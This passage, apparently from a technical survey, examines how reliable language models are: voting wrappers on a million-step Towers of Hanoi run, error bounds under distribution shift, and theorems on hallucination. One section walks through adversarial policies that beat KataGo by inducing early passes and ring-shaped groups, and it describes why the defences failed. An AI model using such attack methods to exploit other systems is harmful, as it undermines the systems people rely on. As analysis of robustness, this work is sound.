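The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each call made several moves instead of one, the expected amount of computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences of moves would have to match.

The system solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least three votes per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the total cost for several models from their prices and error rates. They report that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

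They also supplied the whole solution method in the prompt. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move of another disk. This rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and a short ordinary program can carry it out. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step and used these answers to estimate error rates and choose the model and $k$. They present the experiment as a test of whether models can reliably follow clear instructions, not whether they can find a strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes the experiment as the execution of a known plan.

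In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the models had to choose by vote how to break up each problem. With enough votes, they solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Voting selects the model's most common answer. On some step, the model might be right 40% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer wins once it leads by $k$ votes, the right answer then wins with probability 23% at $k = 3$ and 1.7% at $k = 10$, so more votes make the result worse. In a long task, one such step is enough to ruin the whole solution, even if the average error rate is tiny.

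The Hanoi run came close to this at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the largest disk on a peg, disk 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These answers contained the same move but gave the new position in two different ways, so they counted as separate candidates and split the wrong vote. Extra samples after the run confirmed that the right answer was the most common one.

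Votes on the same step were also wrong together more often than they would be by chance. If every vote had an independent error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first two votes would both be wrong on about one of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues counted many more such steps when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers removed some of the repeated errors but not all. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which may help but isn't guaranteed to, because the position stays the same.

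A random self-reduction replaces the original question with random ones. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer for 1,234 × 5,678 modulo a million, so repeating the question doesn't help. The multiplication wrapper instead queries the model on four random products, and the chance that 1,234 × 5,678 is among them is at most four in $10^{12}$. The wrapper draws new random numbers for each attempt in the vote, so the attempts are independent even if the model is deterministic.

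### What a wrapper does to a lower bound

A lower bound for a single pass remains true when someone adds a wrapper. Whether it also limits the whole system depends on how the wrapper works.

The multiplication wrapper can make all its calls at the same time. The calls, additions and vote then form a constant-depth circuit that is larger than the original by a polynomial factor. A lower bound against all constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size therefore also applies to the wrapper. The bound still applies if the wrapper uses random bits, because a designer could fix them in advance, as in the proof by He and colleagues about products in $A_5$. That proof shows that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no single-pass model is usually right about these products, so a wrapper has none to correct.

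A bound on a specific size is easier to avoid, because the wrapper makes the system larger. But for parity, correcting the small threshold circuit this way takes many more gates than building an exact circuit directly.

Each model call in the Hanoi system takes as input the position that the previous call produced, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the task, as in a chain of thought. A constant-depth lower bound therefore does not apply to the system as a whole. The system also uses ordinary code to check formats, count votes and pass positions between calls. If this code is unrestricted, it can solve the puzzle without the model.

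Even the shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, and the model makes one pass for each token. That round alone took at least 268 million passes.

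## When is a low average error enough to trust a model?

Most tasks have no known self-reduction, so users often have to accept a model's small error rate $\varepsilon$ on the inputs its testers drew. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often people use the model, how much their inputs differ from the test inputs, and whether anyone is trying to make the model fail.

### Many uses of the same model

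If the inputs in use follow the test distribution, $N$ uses produce $\varepsilon N$ errors on average. If the uses are also independent, the chance that none of them goes wrong is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

The 401-gate parity circuit is wrong on about 3 in 100,000 random strings. Over a million random strings it makes about 30 mistakes, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 10 trillion. Those mistakes are harmless if each one only makes a computer read a file twice, but much worse if each one releases a wrong payment.

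The same error rate is harder to accept when a single mistake ruins a long job. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, half of all jobs with 693 steps finish without a mistake. For 99% to finish without one, jobs can have at most 10 steps.

The more a model will be used, the more tests it needs. After $m$ random tests without a failure, the error rate may still be as high as $3/m$, so $N$ uses may cause up to $3N/m$ errors on average. To be 95% confident of fewer than one expected error in a million uses, a tester needs more than three million random tests without a failure.

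### Inputs that differ from the test inputs

Suppose the tests came from a distribution $D$, but the inputs in use follow another distribution $D'$. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in testing, then

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(M) = \sum_{x:\,M(x)\neq f(x)} D'(x) \;\leq\; K\sum_{x:\,M(x)\neq f(x)} D(x) = K\varepsilon.$$

An adder for ten-digit numbers that fails only when a carry runs through all ten columns gets 4.5 of every 10 billion random sums wrong. In use, 30% of the numbers might start with a 1, compared with 10% in the tests. If no other first digit exceeds 30% and the remaining digits stay random, each number is at most 3 times as likely as in the tests and each pair at most 9 times, so the error rate in use is at most about 4 in a billion.

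The same model might be used to update a counter, and one in 1,000 of its uses might be the sum 9,999,999,999 + 1. That pair has a probability of $10^{-20}$ in the tests, so $K$ is at least $10^{17}$ and $K\varepsilon$ is far above 1. The bound then gives no information, and the model is wrong at least once in 1,000 uses.

For long inputs, $K$ can be huge even if the shift looks mild. If each word of a prompt can be 10% more likely in use than in testing, independently of the others, then $K$ is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, for a 100-word prompt and about $10^{41}$ for a 1,000-word prompt. The error rate in use may still be low, but the test results no longer guarantee it.

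### Someone who looks for failures

An attacker who tries random inputs and can check the answers needs $1/\varepsilon$ tries on average to find a failure, and about $3/\varepsilon$ to find one with 95% probability. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 and 30,000 tries. Finding a failure of the adder above would take about 2.2 billion random sums, or 26 days at a thousand sums per second. The attacker can then resubmit that sum, and the model will get it wrong every time.

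Attackers need fewer tries if the failures have a pattern. If they know a set that contains a share $s$ of the inputs and a share $c$ of the failures, they need only $s/(c\varepsilon)$ tries on average. In Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiment on checking 10-bit sums, a third of the held-out inputs contained 90% of those that any model got wrong. Knowing which third would make the search about 2.7 times faster. An attacker who suspects that carries are the problem needs only one try against the adder that fails on long carries.

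### Superhuman Go programs

The best-known case of a very strong system with exploitable failures is in Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. The attacking programs could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and they trained on games against fixed copies of it.

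The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (looking ahead at possible moves), and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

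Both attackers lose to amateurs, so they did not win by playing Go well. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's results against ordinary opponents don't measure how well it plays in positions that those opponents almost never create. Go has around $10^{172}$ positions, so random search would have been a poor way to find these. The attackers instead used the results of earlier games to choose better moves in later ones. Because the failures followed a pattern, the attackers could win repeatedly once they had found it.

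Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start at most a few tenths of a percent of the training games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8% as much computation as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. With 65,536 search steps per move, the strongest network tested, from May 2024, still lost 56% of games to a ring attack.

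As another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, usually losing only a few percent of games. But a newly trained attacker that had never seen the intermediate versions beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move, after less than 5% as much training computation. They also built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether the old design had caused the problem. It played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks.

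Human players find the new ring attacks similar to the old one and about as easy to stop. Training on one kind of ring gave KataGo only partial protection against others. Each defence lowered the error rate on the attacks used in training, but each new attacker produced a different distribution of positions. A model's worst-case error is its highest average error over all distributions, so a defence that works against a fixed list of attacks can leave the worst-case error unchanged.

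### Errors on infinitely many inputs

Some theorists argue that language models can never be fully reliable, however they are built. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that some program produces its answer to every input and always finishes. Their proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

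1. List all the models under consideration as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. List all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$
2. Let the correct answer $f(s_i)$ be some string that differs from all of $h_0(s_i), \dots, h_i(s_i)$. A program can find one by running the first $i + 1$ models and picking a string that none of them returned.
3. Model $h_k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and on every later input, so every model in the list errs on infinitely many inputs.

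The proof requires a program that lists the models. A program can list all models whose running time is at most polynomial in the input length, which according to Xu and colleagues include every language model proposed by 2024. No program can list exactly the computable functions that always finish. For these, the paper proves only the much weaker result that each model errs infinitely often on some task, which may depend on the model. For a single model, one such task is to give any answer other than the one it gives.

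If the models can be listed, there is a single task $f$ on which every one of them errs, just as in a worst-case lower bound. But nobody would set this task, because its correct answers are chosen only to differ from the models' answers. The guaranteed errors may also begin very late in the list of inputs. If the models are ordered by program length and the inputs by input length, a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters comes so late in its list that the proof guarantees errors only on inputs of around 14 gigabytes.

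Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, and that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as databases or human control. They say their theorem about all computable models doesn't apply to a model with such aids, because the aids give the model information about the correct answers beyond its training examples. But a language model with a calculator is still a computable system, so the diagonal argument also yields a task that the combination gets wrong. An aid avoids this problem only if it already has access to $f$.

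The theorem contains no probabilities, which Xu and colleagues list among its limitations. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, on this gap. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, if a string has length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, infinitely many strings have more than 30 characters, but their total probability is about one in a billion.

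Suzuki and colleagues prove that a single training method can make the probability of an error as small as desired, whatever the correct answers and the input distribution are. The proof makes two assumptions about the data:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions in use, and every training answer is acceptable.
- There are enough of them. To say in advance how many are enough, one also has to know how quickly long inputs become rare.

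The training method is rote memorisation. The model stores every question with its answer and returns an empty string for any question it has not seen. With enough data, the stored questions cover almost all the probability. But the data the proof requires grows exponentially with the input length. Suppose the inputs use 27 symbols, and only one in 200 is longer than 20 characters. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula requires about $10^{34}$ examples.

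Suzuki and colleagues also show that without further assumptions about language, no other method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. They don't claim that real models need so much data. They conclude that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument.

This reply answers the diagonal argument, but it doesn't help a fixed-size model much, because the memoriser grows with its data. By the counting bound, a model with a fixed number of bits can't compute most functions on enough inputs, even if some errors are allowed. The reply also assumes that the questions the model gets in use will keep coming from the same distribution as its training data. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether very rare errors matter depends on the application, and an attacker needs to find only one.

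### Facts that occur once in the training data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often a model states falsehoods. It concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training data consist of $N$ questions with correct answers, where some of the answers may be "I don't know". Let $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that receive a real answer exactly once, divided by $N$. If every question has at least $E$ plausible wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%,

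$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

The main term comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a random sample occur only once, the next fact drawn has about a 20% chance of being new. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates.

The term $\delta$ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability under the model and under the training distribution of all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/E$. The usual training loss pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A well-calibrated model therefore gives definite answers about as often as they appear in the training data, even when it is guessing.

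For birthdays, $E$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the bound is 18.0% minus $\delta$. With a million examples, it is 7.7% minus $\delta$, because the third term grows to almost 12 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient training method whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly tight with enough data.

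This average-case bound applies to questions drawn as in the training data. Users who ask mostly about famous people will see fewer errors, since a birthday such as Einstein's occurs many times in that data. An earlier version of the result, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), likewise finds no statistical reason for a model to invent references to articles if most articles appear in the data more than once. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large compared with the number of statements missing from it.

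The bound doesn't depend on the model's size. A larger model would still lack the missing birthdays, but more data would help. If almost every question people ask occurs many times in the data, the singleton rate approaches zero, and so does the bound. Suzuki and colleagues' positive result relies on this same situation, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

Kalai and colleagues also have a bound that does depend on the architecture. Suppose each question has one right answer and at least $C - 1$ wrong ones. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error rate that any setting of the parameters reaches when the model has to classify answers as right or wrong, with right and wrong answers equally common. The model then gives wrong answers at a rate of at least

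$$2\left(1 - \frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}.$$

They apply it to trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model receives the same input for each. Here $C = 2$ and $\mathrm{opt} = 1/2$, and the model is wrong at least half the time.

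Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to match the distribution of their training text and have had no further training. A database combined with a calculator can avoid ever stating a falsehood by answering a fixed set of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. This system is not exact in the sense used here, because "I don't know" is not the correct answer, but users can see when it has failed.

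How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. For a penalty of 9 points, that threshold is 90%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on them if it always guesses.

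### From running time to unreliable agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that language models cannot reliably carry out tasks above a certain complexity, and that agents built on them cannot check each other's work. An agent here is a language model that takes actions on its own, such as booking travel or writing software.

They start from the estimate that a model with internal lists of $d$ numbers performs about $N^2 d$ operations to process $N$ tokens, which limits its work on every input. But the formula is inaccurate for short prompts. In their own measurement, a model with about 3 billion parameters used 109 billion operations on 17 tokens. This is about two operations per parameter for each token, so most of the work grew in proportion to $N$, not $N^2$.

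The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that some problems can be solved with a larger time limit but not with a smaller one. This is a worst-case claim. An algorithm that keeps to the smaller limit must be wrong on some inputs to such a problem, but it may be right on almost all of them.

Sikka and Sikka argue that everyday tasks are among these problems mostly by citing the running times of particular algorithms. For example, the usual method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. But an algorithm's running time doesn't prove that the task needs that much time, and faster methods for multiplying matrices exist. Even $n^3$ doesn't exceed $N^2 d$, because a prompt that writes out the matrices has at least $n^2$ tokens, which makes $N^2 d$ at least $n^4 d$. Another of their examples is listing every string of $k$ tokens from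 a given set. This does take exponential time because the answer is so long, but a model that writes out the list makes a pass for each token of it. Counting the strings, which they treat as equally hard, takes only a short calculation.

They conclude from these premises that a model given such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The time hierarchy theorem supports this for some inputs, but they extend the claim to all inputs. They acknowledge that the model may happen to give the right answer, but they count that as a hallucination too, because the model didn't carry out the necessary steps. Under this definition, their conclusion implies nothing about how often the answers are wrong.

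The claim about agents checking agents has a similar gap. In the example, an agent has to check whether a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with all $19!/2$ routes would take about $6 \times 10^{16}$ comparisons, but a standard method from the 1960s, which builds up the best partial routes, needs only about 400 million operations. The task is still hard for large numbers of cities, unless widely held assumptions about complexity are wrong, but that too is a worst-case statement.

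Checking is also often easier than solving, although Sikka and Sikka say that checking a task of complexity $n^3$ would in general take at least $n^3$ steps. To check a claimed matrix product $AB = C$, an agent can draw a random list $x$ of zeros and ones and compare $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. This takes on the order of $n^2$ steps and detects a wrong product at least half the time. After 20 such checks, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

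Sikka and Sikka doubt that a chain of thought lets models escape the limit, because each token still comes from the same bounded operation and the number of tokens is too small for many tasks. Any long computation consists of simple steps, so the bounded operation is not an obstacle in itself. The number of tokens is a real limit, but how much it matters depends on the task and the budget. Sikka and Sikka mention the Towers of Hanoi as a puzzle on which reasoning models fail. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues' voting system solved a version with more than a million moves, though its prompt supplied the method.

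Proving that agents are unreliable in ordinary use would require an average-case lower bound for the tasks people delegate to them, and the bound would have to apply to the whole system, including its chain of thought and tools. None of the bounds in the earlier sections does this. Even the strong average-case result for products in $A_5$ covers only a single pass and assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

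### The case for exactness

György and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for exactness in deductive reasoning, where new conclusions follow from given facts and rules. Their examples include applying tax law, calculating insurance payouts and working out shipping costs. In these tasks each well-formed question has a definite set of correct answers, and one wrong step can make the conclusion wrong. They don't claim that exactness is impossible, and they don't ask for it in tasks such as image recognition, where only examples define the right answer.

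György and colleagues argue for exactness mainly because the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know what distribution its inputs will follow. Developers usually collect broad training data, test the system on benchmarks, add data where it does badly, and train again. The researchers see this endless cycle as a sign that developers want a system that works on every distribution, and therefore on every input. Exactness would also spare developers from deciding which failures are acceptable.

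György and colleagues illustrate the problem with small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and some rules of the form "if frail then grumpy", and asks whether a certain conclusion follows. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had generated such puzzles by two methods, both of which can produce every puzzle, but with different probabilities. A transformer trained on puzzles from one method was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the same method but did badly on those from the other. György and colleagues trained a model to write out its reasoning steps, and its accuracy was 100% on puzzles from the method used in training and 99.9% on the others. The remaining errors show that the model was still not exact, even though it had learned the right procedure almost perfectly.

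One of the four objections György and colleagues discuss is that existing methods work well and may eventually remove all the mistakes that matter. They accept that this could happen, but reply that even rare errors become a safety concern as societies let AI systems do more on their own. They also think naming the goal clearly would speed up progress.

Another objection is that nobody could verify exactness. Even comparing two $m$-bit numbers involves $2^{2m}$ possible inputs. György and colleagues hope that formal verification and research on the inner workings of networks will help, and suggest that a fixed output format could remove some of the ambiguity of language. They add that a training method might produce exact models even if nobody could confirm that a particular model is exact. That reply may satisfy a researcher who designs training methods, but not a user who must decide whether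 to rely on one model.

The other two objections concern systems that combine learning with symbolic methods. In some of these, learning only guides a search, so György and colleagues say that bad learning can slow the system but cannot make its answers wrong. This is convincing for AlphaProof, which produces formal mathematical proofs, because a proof checker examines the result. They also name AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose design KataGo follows. The search in such a program ensures that its moves are legal, but the attacks on KataGo show that it doesn't ensure good moves. György and colleagues also point out that this approach only works for inputs already in symbolic form.

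If the input is in ordinary language, a learned model can translate it into symbols first. The answer is then right only if the translation is right. György and colleagues cite a system by Lin and colleagues that correctly translated 76% of mathematical statements from the kind of data it had trained on and 46% from other data.

The argument for exactness is weakest where it moves from an unknown distribution to all distributions. A developer who doesn't know the exact distribution may still know that it is close to the test distribution, and then $K\varepsilon$ limits the error. This works for short inputs in a stable setting, such as reading amounts from a company's own invoices. It gives little assurance for long chains of reasoning, where $K$ is extremely large, and none against attackers, who choose their inputs after studying the model. The argument for exactness is much stronger in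 those cases, but the lower bounds limit where exactness is possible. If TC0 and NC1 differ, for example, no family of constant-depth transformers with $O(\log n)$ bits per number can be exact on the hat problem in a single pass. The developer then has to allow a longer computation or restrict the inputs.

### How reliable models are on simple exact tasks

György and colleagues cite many failures of language models on easy problems, such as counting, simple ciphers and word problems about families. In one test of travel planning, GPT-4 succeeded 0.6% of the time. These results date from mid-2025 or earlier. György and colleagues say that newer models often fix the reported problems, but they expect people to keep finding new failures of the same kind.

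In experiments from 2026, small transformers trained for a single task were highly reliable but not always exact. In the work of He and colleagues, models that wrote out running products made almost no mistakes. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained models to check sums, and some passed every test but still contained errors.

General language models did much worse when they had to track many steps, as Qwen3 did with long series of rotations. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, language models that answered directly solved only 2 of 17 kinds of task, but GPT-5 solved most of them using a chain of thought. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

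Even a model that counts as successful may make many errors. In that comparison, a model could get one in twenty answers wrong on a yes/no task and still count as having solved it. A perfect score on the 200 problems of each kind in the Qwen3 tests would be consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 wrong answers in a million uses.
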